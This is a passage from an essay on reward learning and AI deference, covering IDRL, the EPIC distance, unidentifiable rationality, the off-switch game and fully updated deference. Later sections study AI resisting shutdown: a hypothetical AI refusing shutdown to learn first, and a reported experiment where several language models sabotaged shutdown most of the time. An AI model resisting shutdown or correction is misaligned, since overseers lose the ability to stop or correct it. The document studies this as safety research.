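Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, developed a more general method, usually shortened to IDRL. The learner repeats four steps:

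1. It samples several reward functions from its current belief and finds an approximately optimal policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. It picks the two candidates whose difference in expected return is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question that should reveal the most about that difference.
4. It updates its belief with the answer.

When the learner runs out of questions, it adopts the best policy for its average estimate of the rewards. If its beliefs are Gaussian, steps 2 and 3 become simple, because the most uncertain difference is the one with the largest variance and the best question is the one that leaves the smallest variance.

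Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that collects food for a human. It has only four moves and doesn't know how much she likes cherries, pears, apples or corn, but it can ask her to rate each one. Only two policies could be optimal. Both collect the cherry and neither can collect the pear, but one collects the apple and the other the corn. Ignoring discounting, the difference in their returns is

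(cherry + apple) − (cherry + corn) = apple − corn

If the four ratings are independent and each have variance 1, this difference has variance 2. Learning the exact rating of the cherry or the pear leaves the variance at 2. Learning the apple's exact rating reduces it to 1, and learning the corn's as well reduces it to 0. The robot therefore needs two questions, while learning the whole reward function would take four.

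IDRL filters out useless questions mainly in its first step. If one policy is certain to beat another but by an unknown amount, IDRL never asks about the size of the difference, because the worse policy is not optimal under any sampled reward function and so never becomes a candidate. If one policy is optimal under every sampled reward function, IDRL has no pair of policies to ask about.

In the main experiment, simulated robots called Swimmer and Ant had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated clips of their behaviour. After 20 questions, the learned policies had the following regret:

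| How the learner chose its questions | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The older rule did no better than random questions. IDRL learned much better policies, although its model of the reward function wasn't necessarily more accurate overall. IDRL asked first about places near the start and moved on as the robot learned to walk, while the other learners spread their questions along the whole corridor. Each IDRL run took about 40 hours of computing time, compared with 2 or 3 hours for the alternatives.

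IDRL's gains were smaller in other experiments. In a driving simulator, it was only slightly better than the older rule. On a set of standard movement tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questioning on a few tasks, including one with a running cheetah.

Lindner and colleagues also acknowledge that a method designed to find a good policy in one environment may not learn a reward function that works well in others. In an example from Mindermann and colleagues, Alice is training an agent to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Among the training flights, a $7 nonstop is best whether or not she minds overnight flights, so a learner that only has to choose among those flights has no reason to ask. Mindermann and colleagues' learner instead asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that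 favours a $6 overnight flight and one that favours an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, which lets the learner choose correctly when the nonstop isn't available. Some of the questions that the older rule wastes in a fixed environment become useful if the environment changes.

### A distance that ignores harmless differences

A learner could compromise by ignoring only those differences between reward functions that are harmless in many environments. It then needs a way to measure the differences that remain. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, introduced one called the EPIC distance. (EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison.)

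The calculation has two stages. The first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

Here S and S' are random states from the same distribution, A is a random action, and E averages over all three. If somebody adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the original rewards, the extra terms cancel and C stays the same. The second stage computes the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards and turns it into a distance:

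distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Correlation doesn't change when you multiply one set of numbers by a positive constant or add a constant to it. So the distance is 0 between two reward functions that differ only by shaping, positive scaling or an added constant, and it reaches 1 when the adjusted rewards are exact opposites. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this distance is a pseudometric because two different functions can be at distance 0.

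Gleave and colleagues found that the EPIC distance between a learned reward function and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned one would do, even in unseen environments. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first stage uses rewards for steps outside the training data, where a learned reward function can be badly wrong.

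*STARC* proves that a small EPIC distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to what is at stake, because EPIC doesn't remove redistribution. Suppose Harriet's reward function and its exact opposite are both given the same enormous bonus for delivering the coffee and the same enormous penalty for spilling it, balanced to average zero on the hall floor as it is. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions is then tiny, but they still rank her routes in opposite orders.

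The added constant is a more serious problem for deference. Robbie's two hypotheses about his humming motor differ only by a constant, so the EPIC distance between them is zero if the calculation covers only the steps he takes while running. Even if Robbie had an off switch, a learner that chose its questions by this distance would never ask about the hum unless its designer included the off state in the comparison.

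### Learning a reward function only as far as it matters

Ellis and colleagues let the designer decide which differences matter. The designer supplies a function f that scores how well two reward functions agree, such as minus the EPIC distance between them. Ideally, the learner would choose questions that bring its reward function into agreement with the human's, but it doesn't know hers. It therefore draws pairs of reward functions, R₁ and R₂, from its own belief, and asks the question that should make them agree as much as possible:

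choose the question that maximises E[f(R₁, R₂) after the answer]

Each draw stands in for the human's true reward function. When f uses the EPIC distance, it reaches its maximum of 0 once the remaining reward functions differ only in ways that EPIC ignores. Further questions are then useless, even if infinitely many reward functions are still possible. The older rule is a special case in which f scores the probability that the learner assigns to the exact parameters.

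The stopping point depends heavily on f. The two reward functions described earlier agreed that going left was best but disagreed about going right and straight on. Neither shaping nor rescaling turns one into the other, so a learner using EPIC would keep asking until it had identified the correct one, while a learner using IDRL would stop. The extra questions would be useful if a tree might fall across the left path.

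Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f: the EPIC distance, a comparison of how well two reward functions predicted the human's answers, and ρ-projection. ρ-projection turns the returns of a fixed set of trajectories into Boltzmann choice probabilities and compares those. It ignores an added constant but not a change of scale, so it would count a coffee worth 10 and a coffee worth 20 as different.

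In all three of their tests, the learner asked about one domain but would use the reward function in another:

- In an artificial problem, the reward depended on 15 features, and ten of them had a different distribution in the second domain.
- A simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient. The questions showed one make of arm, and the learner had to apply the reward to another.
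- A learner asked about the quality of comments in a Reddit forum on veterinary questions, and then had to judge comments in a philosophy forum.

The new learners beat the older rule in all three tests, by up to 85 percent on learning rewards that transfer. In the Reddit test, however, the version based on predicting answers scored higher on ρ-projection than the version designed for that measure.

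These results don't isolate the benefit of ignoring ambiguity that doesn't affect behaviour. The measures of agreement could use examples from the second domain, while the older rule used no information about where the reward function would be applied. Some of the gain must come from that extra information. The human was also simulated, and tuned so that about 95 percent of its answers matched its reward function.

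### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Bajgar and colleagues now treat learning a reward function and learning a good policy as separate goals with separate rules. They note that a learner that knows one action is better than another may need no more information about the rewards to choose correctly, although someone studying the motives of mice in a maze would want more. Their rule for policies sorts each alternative action into one of three classes: no better than the planned action, better by less than ε(1 − γ), or better by at least that much. The learner then requests the demonstration it expects to be most informative about these classes. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.1, because losing 0.1 at every step forever gives a total discounted loss of 1. If the planned action is best under every hypothesis, all its alternatives are in the first class and the learner has nothing more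 to learn about them. They prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed to make a loss above ε unlikely, even when the human makes mistakes.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines the information gain of new feedback relative to the intended use of the reward function, so the same feedback can be informative for one use but not another.

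The older rule of seeking information about the reward is still in use. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in a simulated moon landing, both this rule and one aimed at reducing the risk of regret did substantially better than random questioning.

Other methods start with recorded behaviour and choose which steps a human should label with rewards. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) chooses labels to improve the policy instead of the reward estimate. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) prioritises uncertain rewards in places that a good policy would visit. This should save many labels, but it filters them more crudely than IDRL does. On the food map, every good policy collects the cherry, so the learner could still request a cherry rating that doesn't change its policy.

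### Assistants that decide when to ask

Developers of language-model assistants choose between the same rules. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) values a question by how far the answer shifts the assistant's belief towards the user's true goal. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, instead have the assistant estimate how much the answer would improve its final choice, and ask only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

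The failures occurred when the penalty for asking questions was large. In one game with the largest penalty, the assistant scored −0.96, while an assistant that never asked scored 0. An assistant with accurate beliefs would not expect to score below 0, since it could always ask nothing. The language model must have overestimated the value of the answers.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) give the cleanest comparison of the two rules in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They built an assistant that asks when it expects a better result from asking than from acting, and a second that differs only in valuing certainty about the user's intent instead of a better result. On ambiguous factual questions, with a small language model, the first assistant's best score for correctness was 0.553, after an average of 5.6 questions. The second asked as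 many as 9 questions and never reached 0.54.

They also tested the first assistant on household tasks, such as cooking an omelette for someone with unstated preferences about milk. It satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly as many as an assistant that always asked, but it asked only one eleventh as many questions. When it could also see examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent, compared with 44 percent for a model trained specifically to ask for clarification.

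More reasoning did not make up for the lack of a rule of this kind. Ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions at higher effort settings, and seemed to use the extra effort to compose an answer rather than to consider whether to ask.

These experiments support the theory about asking. Learners often do as well or better with fewer questions when they ask only about what could change their choice. This counts against the hopeful argument, because answering questions takes people's time, which gives developers a practical reason to build systems that ignore policy-invariant ambiguity.

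They provide much less evidence about off switches. The closest evidence comes from a version of the factual-question test in which the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards. In this version, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant relied on corrections and asked fewer questions. Questions and corrections together totalled 3.6 per conversation, compared with 6.9 for the twin, with nearly equal correctness (0.57 and 0.58). But the assistant had no way to block a correction, and the conversation ended only when the user accepted an answer.

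None of these experiments tests whether a system accepts being switched off. Such a test would have to give the system a way to keep running against the human's wishes, like the option to bypass Harriet in the off-switch game. A system that asks good questions might still take that option because, as Neth pointed out, a robot can be willing to hear an answer but not to defer to it.

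## Ambiguity that changes the best policy but cannot be resolved

Most of Robbie's doubts so far have been harmless, like his doubt about the value of a coffee, or temporary, like his doubt about the hum. A defender of the hopeful argument could reply that human values are ambiguous in a worse way. People make systematic mistakes, so their behaviour may fit reward functions that call for opposite actions, and watching people for longer may never show which function is right.

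### A reward function and its opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this precise. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is a planner. The planner, which includes all her biases, turns a reward function into a policy. A pair fits her policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the robot already knows π perfectly, so it can learn nothing more by watching her.

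Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any policy π, the proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. If Harriet goes through the garden by rote, Robbie can't learn anything about what she wants from her route.

Few people would accept that as a description of Harriet, but there is a more troublesome one. Define the planner −p as the one that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs then cancel:

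(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

So a Harriet who wants coffee and plans perfectly behaves exactly like one who hates coffee and always picks the worst option:

| | Stay in the kitchen | Hall | Garden | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery is worth 10, and she picks the best option | 0 | 7.2 | 8.1 | Garden |
| Delivery is worth −10, and she picks the worst option | 0 | −7.2 | −8.1 | Garden |

If the first row is right, Robbie should fetch her coffee. If the second is right, he should keep it away from her.

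Her mistakes don't help him either. In the left/right example, Harriet goes left 88 percent of the time whether β = 0.5 with a gap of 4 in favour of left, or β = −0.5 with a gap of 4 in favour of right. The theorems showing that Robbie can recover the reward function from her errors assume that he knows β, including its sign.

Watching Harriet in more environments can't resolve the ambiguity, because an anti-rational Harriet would pick the worst option in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with the ambiguity that comes from watching an optimal person in too few environments, which more varied environments can resolve. They also cite an earlier result that if a robot can't rule out any reward function, its regret under some reward function will be at least half the largest possible, whatever policy it follows.

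### Can simplicity decide?

A preference for simpler explanations gives Robbie little reason to reject the coffee-hating Harriet, even though that explanation seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description. A program for (p, R) needs only a short addition to produce (−p, −R), and vice versa, so the shortest programs for the two have nearly the same length.

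Even a small difference in length can matter. If one pair needed 10 more bits than the other, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit would favour the shorter pair by 1,024 to 1. But which pair is shorter may depend on the choice of programming language, which is not evidence about Harriet.

Some even stranger pairs are close to the shortest possible, because any program that produces Harriet's policy π needs only a few more lines to produce one of them. In one such pair, Harriet wants nothing and follows π by rote. In another, she gets a reward of 1 whenever she does what π prescribes, and she acts greedily to get it.

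Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any reasonable account of a person is much longer, because it has to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of Harriet would have to include the sizes of many such effects. It would also have to specify which of her habits count as mistakes, and people disagree about that, sometimes with their own earlier judgements.

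This conjecture is the weakest part of the paper. An accurate account of Harriet's wants and biases could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate her behaviour. The rote version has to include her policy, so it would then be no shorter. But this wouldn't rule out the pair with the flipped signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that can't be inferred from behaviour alone. People must share some of them, since they often agree about what somebody else wants and when she is being irrational.

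Economists rely on such assumptions too. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses rational expectations, the strong assumption that people's beliefs about what will happen match the true probabilities. This assumption rules out the possibility that Harriet avoids the hall only because she overestimates the risk of a spill. In some settings, researchers can instead treat the reward as known and infer the beliefs, for example by assigning the serving player a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise.

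A weak assumption is enough to exclude the coffee-hating Harriet. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning what to do, and assumes only that her average regret shrinks to zero over time, which would never be true of an anti-rational person. The paper finds that a learner can then infer the person's preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing else about her preferences. The remaining ambiguity is policy-invariant in the environment where she learned, so Robbie doesn't need to resolve it there.

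### Waiting for an answer that is the same either way

Suppose a designer decides not to make any such assumption, hoping that permanent doubt about Harriet's rationality will keep Robbie deferential. In the off-switch game, Robbie then considers two hypotheses equally likely. Either Harriet is rational and the action is worth −1 to her, or she is anti-rational and it is worth 1. She presses the switch in both cases, because a rational Harriet blocks actions that are bad for her and an anti-rational Harriet blocks actions that are good for her.

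| | Rational, U_a = −1 | Anti-rational, U_a = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn the truth, then choose | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Δ is zero, even though the ambiguity affects which policy is best and learning the truth would be worth 0.5. Harriet's answer can't give Robbie any of that value, because he knows in advance what it will be. If he thought the anti-rational hypothesis had a probability of 60 percent, acting would be worth 0.2 and waiting would still be worth 0, so Δ would be −0.2 and he would bypass her.

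The same holds whenever a robot can predict with certainty what the human will do. Waiting is then equivalent to switching itself off if she will press, or to acting at once if she won't. The robot already has both options, so Δ can't be positive.

Robbie could have had a reason to defer before he learned her policy. Suppose he was 90 percent sure that she was rational and, separately, thought the action equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. Waiting would then have been worth 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, while acting would have been worth 0. Once he has learned from watching her that she would press the off switch, he is 90 percent sure that the action is bad, and acting is worth −0.8. He switches himself off without asking. His remaining 10 percent doubt about what she wants no longer gives him any reason to wait for her.

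*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* models a human who is either rational or anti-rational, and lets the chance of each depend on whether the action is good. The value of proposing and waiting is then

Pr(U_a > 0) × Pr(rational | U_a > 0) × E[U_a | U_a > 0] + Pr(U_a < 0) × Pr(anti-rational | U_a < 0) × E[U_a | U_a < 0]

In the example with even odds, she is never rational when the action is good and never anti-rational when it is bad, so both terms are zero. Benavoli and colleagues object that modelling a fallible person as someone who minimises her own utility is unrealistic. That's true, but a robot that makes no assumptions about people can't use that fact.

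We can now say in general when uncertainty gives a robot a reason to defer. A robot that heard Harriet's decision and remained free to do as it liked could always follow her decision, so it would do at least as well as a robot that had to. Hearing her decision can't be worth more than learning U_a itself. Therefore

Δ ≤ VOI(her decision) ≤ VOI(U_a)

Δ is positive only if both of these values of information are positive. The robot's hypotheses must imply different best actions, and the human's behavior must provide useful evidence about which hypothesis is right.

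| Robbie's doubt | Do his hypotheses disagree about the best action? | Does her answer depend on which is right? | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel is worth between 10 and 90 | No | No | 0 |
| She is rational and the action is bad, or anti-rational and it is good | Yes | No | 0 |
| The hotel is worth between −40 and 60 | Yes | Yes | 8 |

Even when both conditions hold, Δ can be negative if she makes enough mistakes, as in Neth's examples.

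*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related limit for systems that learn from a record of somebody's past. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same record but have different best actions. Any method that sees only the record chooses each action with the same probability in both worlds. Its probabilities of choosing the two best actions add up to at most 1, so in at least one world it is right no more than half of the time, however long the record is.

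The paper lists three things that could distinguish the worlds: interventions, justified restrictions on which worlds are possible, and direct, reliable statements of preference. Asking Harriet what she wants helps only if Robbie already makes the normative assumption that she can report her wishes reliably, because an anti-rational Harriet might also say the opposite of what she wants.

### Learning first and acting later

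When both conditions hold, Robbie has a reason to defer, but he also has something to learn, and the reason disappears once he has learned it. The problem of fully updated deference starts from this observation. Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised it as an objection to assistance games. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an example. (CHAI is the research centre that Russell founded at Berkeley.)

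An AI thinks humans want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts to make blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, so it rules out blue. Suppose the other two theories are now equally likely, and that filling the world with the right item is worth 1 and filling it with the wrong one is worth 0. Guessing then has an expected value of 0.5, and so does filling half the world with each.

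If the AI allows the shutdown, humans will pursue their own goals and achieve some value h on the AI's scale. With two equally likely theories, the AI should accept the shutdown if h is above 0.5. With a thousand, guessing would be worth only 0.001, so the AI should defer by accepting the shutdown even if humans would do rather badly.

But the AI could also refuse to be shut down, find out which item humans want, and then make it. That is worth 1 minus the value lost in finding out, which is better than being switched off unless humans would do nearly as well by themselves.

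The argument assumes that no single outcome is nearly optimal under all the theories. Otherwise the AI could choose that outcome, as Robbie chooses the garden, and would have no reason to defer.

A designer can't fix this by making the theories impossible to tell apart. If no evidence could distinguish the theory that favors red paperclips from the one that favors yellow staples, the AI would act on the average of the two. With a 60 percent probability on red, it would make red paperclips without asking anyone. Even if humans could be trusted to do something good under every remaining theory, a more capable AI could probably do the same thing, or something better, itself.

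An AI that foresees all this may resist shutdown before it has learned anything, depending on how fast it learns. Suppose learning takes n steps, γ is 0.9, and humans would achieve 0.5 straight away if they switched the AI off. Learning first is worth 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.53 for six steps and 0.48 for seven, so the AI resists shutdown if it can learn in six steps but accepts it if it needs seven. In this example, the AI stops deferring once it learns fast enough, which is roughly when people would most want it to defer.

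### Replies to the argument

In the exchange reported in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Russell answers that the AI in the example is certain of something absurd. It could be certain of this only if its prior gave zero probability to everything except a few kinds of office supplies. If the prior were instead only slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9 percent of what they could have had, they would probably still do far better than by their own efforts.

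He also points out that continuing to observe is an action like any other. It might use up scarce resources or block a railway line, and the AI can propose it and let a human decide.

This is correct within the off-switch game. If the human is rational and knows what the action is worth, and the robot's beliefs include the truth, Δ is never negative, so the robot never strictly prefers to bypass her. She would stop the robot from observing only if letting it observe were worse for her than switching it off. The reply fails if she sometimes errs or if the robot's beliefs exclude the truth.

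Yudkowsky expects the second of these. He answers that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He thinks that, for any learning rule we can currently state, the average of the remaining theories would be so far from human values that maximising it would be disastrous. A better rule might produce an AI that did what people want, but that AI still wouldn't let them correct a mistake in the rule. According to the post, the crux is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Carey's faulty robot is a small example in which this happens. It is much less clear how likely it is with a carefully designed learning rule.

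michaelcohen (2023), in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests a change of emphasis. What makes an agent cautious, he argues, is not how uncertain it is but how much information it expects to gain, meaning how far it expects its beliefs at some later time to differ from its beliefs now. He adds that this expected gain shrinks toward zero as the agent acts. It has to run out if the agent starts with finitely many hypotheses. With 1,024 equally likely reward functions, for instance, Robbie has 10 bits to learn, and the information he can expect from all his future observations adds up to no more than that.

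Expected information is a better measure of a learner's reason to defer than uncertainty is, but it still counts questions that Robbie has no reason to ask, such as the one about the value of a coffee.

In the comments on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah writes that he doesn't find fully updated deference very compelling. His doubts about the uncertainty approach concern earlier steps. It seems hard to him to write down a set of utility functions that is guaranteed to include the true one, and to interpret observations correctly, because the probability of an observation given a utility function is "arbitrary and not a fact about the world". Armstrong and Mindermann fill this second gap with normative assumptions. If somebody solved both problems, Shah would be content with an AI that prevented people from shutting it down. He calls such a system aligned but not corrigible, meaning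 that it does what people want but doesn't accept correction.

michaelcohen replies that an agent would need a good grasp of the true utility function by the time it stopped learning, and that this might come down to whether it can identify the optimal policy. Shah thinks even that is too strict, since a household robot is fine if it cleans regularly without ever finding the best schedule. Both of them are describing an agent that stops deferring with only harmless ambiguity left. For a designer who trusts the learning process, policy-invariant ambiguity is a good place for it to end.

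A more modest defence is that uncertainty only has to last through development. While a system still has a lot to learn, it has reasons to ask questions and accept corrections, and its designers can use that time to find errors in its hypotheses. Milli and colleagues similarly suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience early on. I find this the most convincing case for the uncertainty approach, but it makes deference only temporary. It also requires that the system learn slowly enough for people to notice what is wrong, and that it not act on conclusions before it has reached them.

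### Deference that doesn't depend on uncertainty

Designers can also try to build in deference directly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* lists three older ideas besides uncertainty: a robot that is indifferent to being interrupted, a robot that can't learn that anyone might shut it down, and a robot that prefers to be shut down. The last is safe because it switches itself off as soon as it can do any damage, but this also limits its usefulness.

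Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives two reasons why an AI might comply when people ask it to shut down. The request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so the AI may change its mind about what is best. It may also care about respecting requests, and so prefer to comply even if everything else turns out the same. He compares this to a dog that wants to eat something but drops it when told to. The first reason is deference from uncertainty and needs both of the conditions above, while the second would apply even to a robot that knew Harriet's reward function exactly.

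A designer who takes the second route has to decide how much weight to give a request. If Robbie gets a bonus of 100 for obeying a shutdown instruction, he will obey when the hotel is worth 50 but not when some other task is worth 150. The lexical priority that Benavoli and colleagues propose avoids this problem. But the robot's preference for being off has to depend on what the human says, since a robot that always valued being off would try to get itself switched off. Benavoli and colleagues admit that this conditional preference is simple to state but hard to learn from preference data. It also doesn't fully replace uncertainty, because Robbie would still need to track his doubts about the hotel to know when to ask about it.

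Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether language models accept shutdown when told to, in an experiment that Thorstad describes. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4 still resisted 2 percent of the time. Google DeepMind researchers later found that explaining to three leading models how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. These results suggest that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions, although a priority stated in a prompt is clearly weaker than one built into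 the system's preferences.

Training a system to value deference also leaves its reward ambiguous, because many reward functions fit the training data but disagree about new situations. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that a system is equally likely to learn any of them. If the system discounts the future only slightly, then for each reward function that favours shutting down in a new situation, swapping two rewards gives another that favours some way of carrying on. When there are many ways to carry on, shutdown is therefore unlikely. Thorstad rejects the assumption, arguing that a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one. I agree that equal probabilities are implausible, but the training data alone don't determine how a system will extend what it has learned about shutdown to new situations.

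Incomplete preferences offer a different solution. Elliott Thornley proved that, under six fairly standard assumptions, an agent will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. He therefore proposes agents that can prefer one trajectory to another only if both have the same length, so they have no preference between a short run and a long one.

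Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents of this kind to collect coins in small gridworlds, where pressing a button could delay shutdown. They rewarded the agents for collecting as many coins as possible in the time available and for choosing each possible run length equally often. According to Thorstad, the agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad objects that an agent loses a lot by being neutral about how long it runs. Suppose an agent can collect one coin before an early shutdown and ten before a late one. An ordinary agent always delays the shutdown and gets ten coins. The neutral agent delays it half of the time and averages 5.5, yet it gets a perfect score for usefulness because the measure compares it only with agents that run for equally long. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. How much the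 loss matters probably depends on why a longer run is possible. Designers may want an agent to be neutral about disabling its off switch, but not about recharging its battery.

Harriet's dislike of the humming motor couldn't affect such an agent's preferences, because the hum lowers the return of every run of the same length by the same amount. The constant that became decisive when Robbie got an off switch would again have no effect on his choices. He would accept being switched off without needing to be uncertain about the hum, but he would also never have a reason to ask whether it bothered her.
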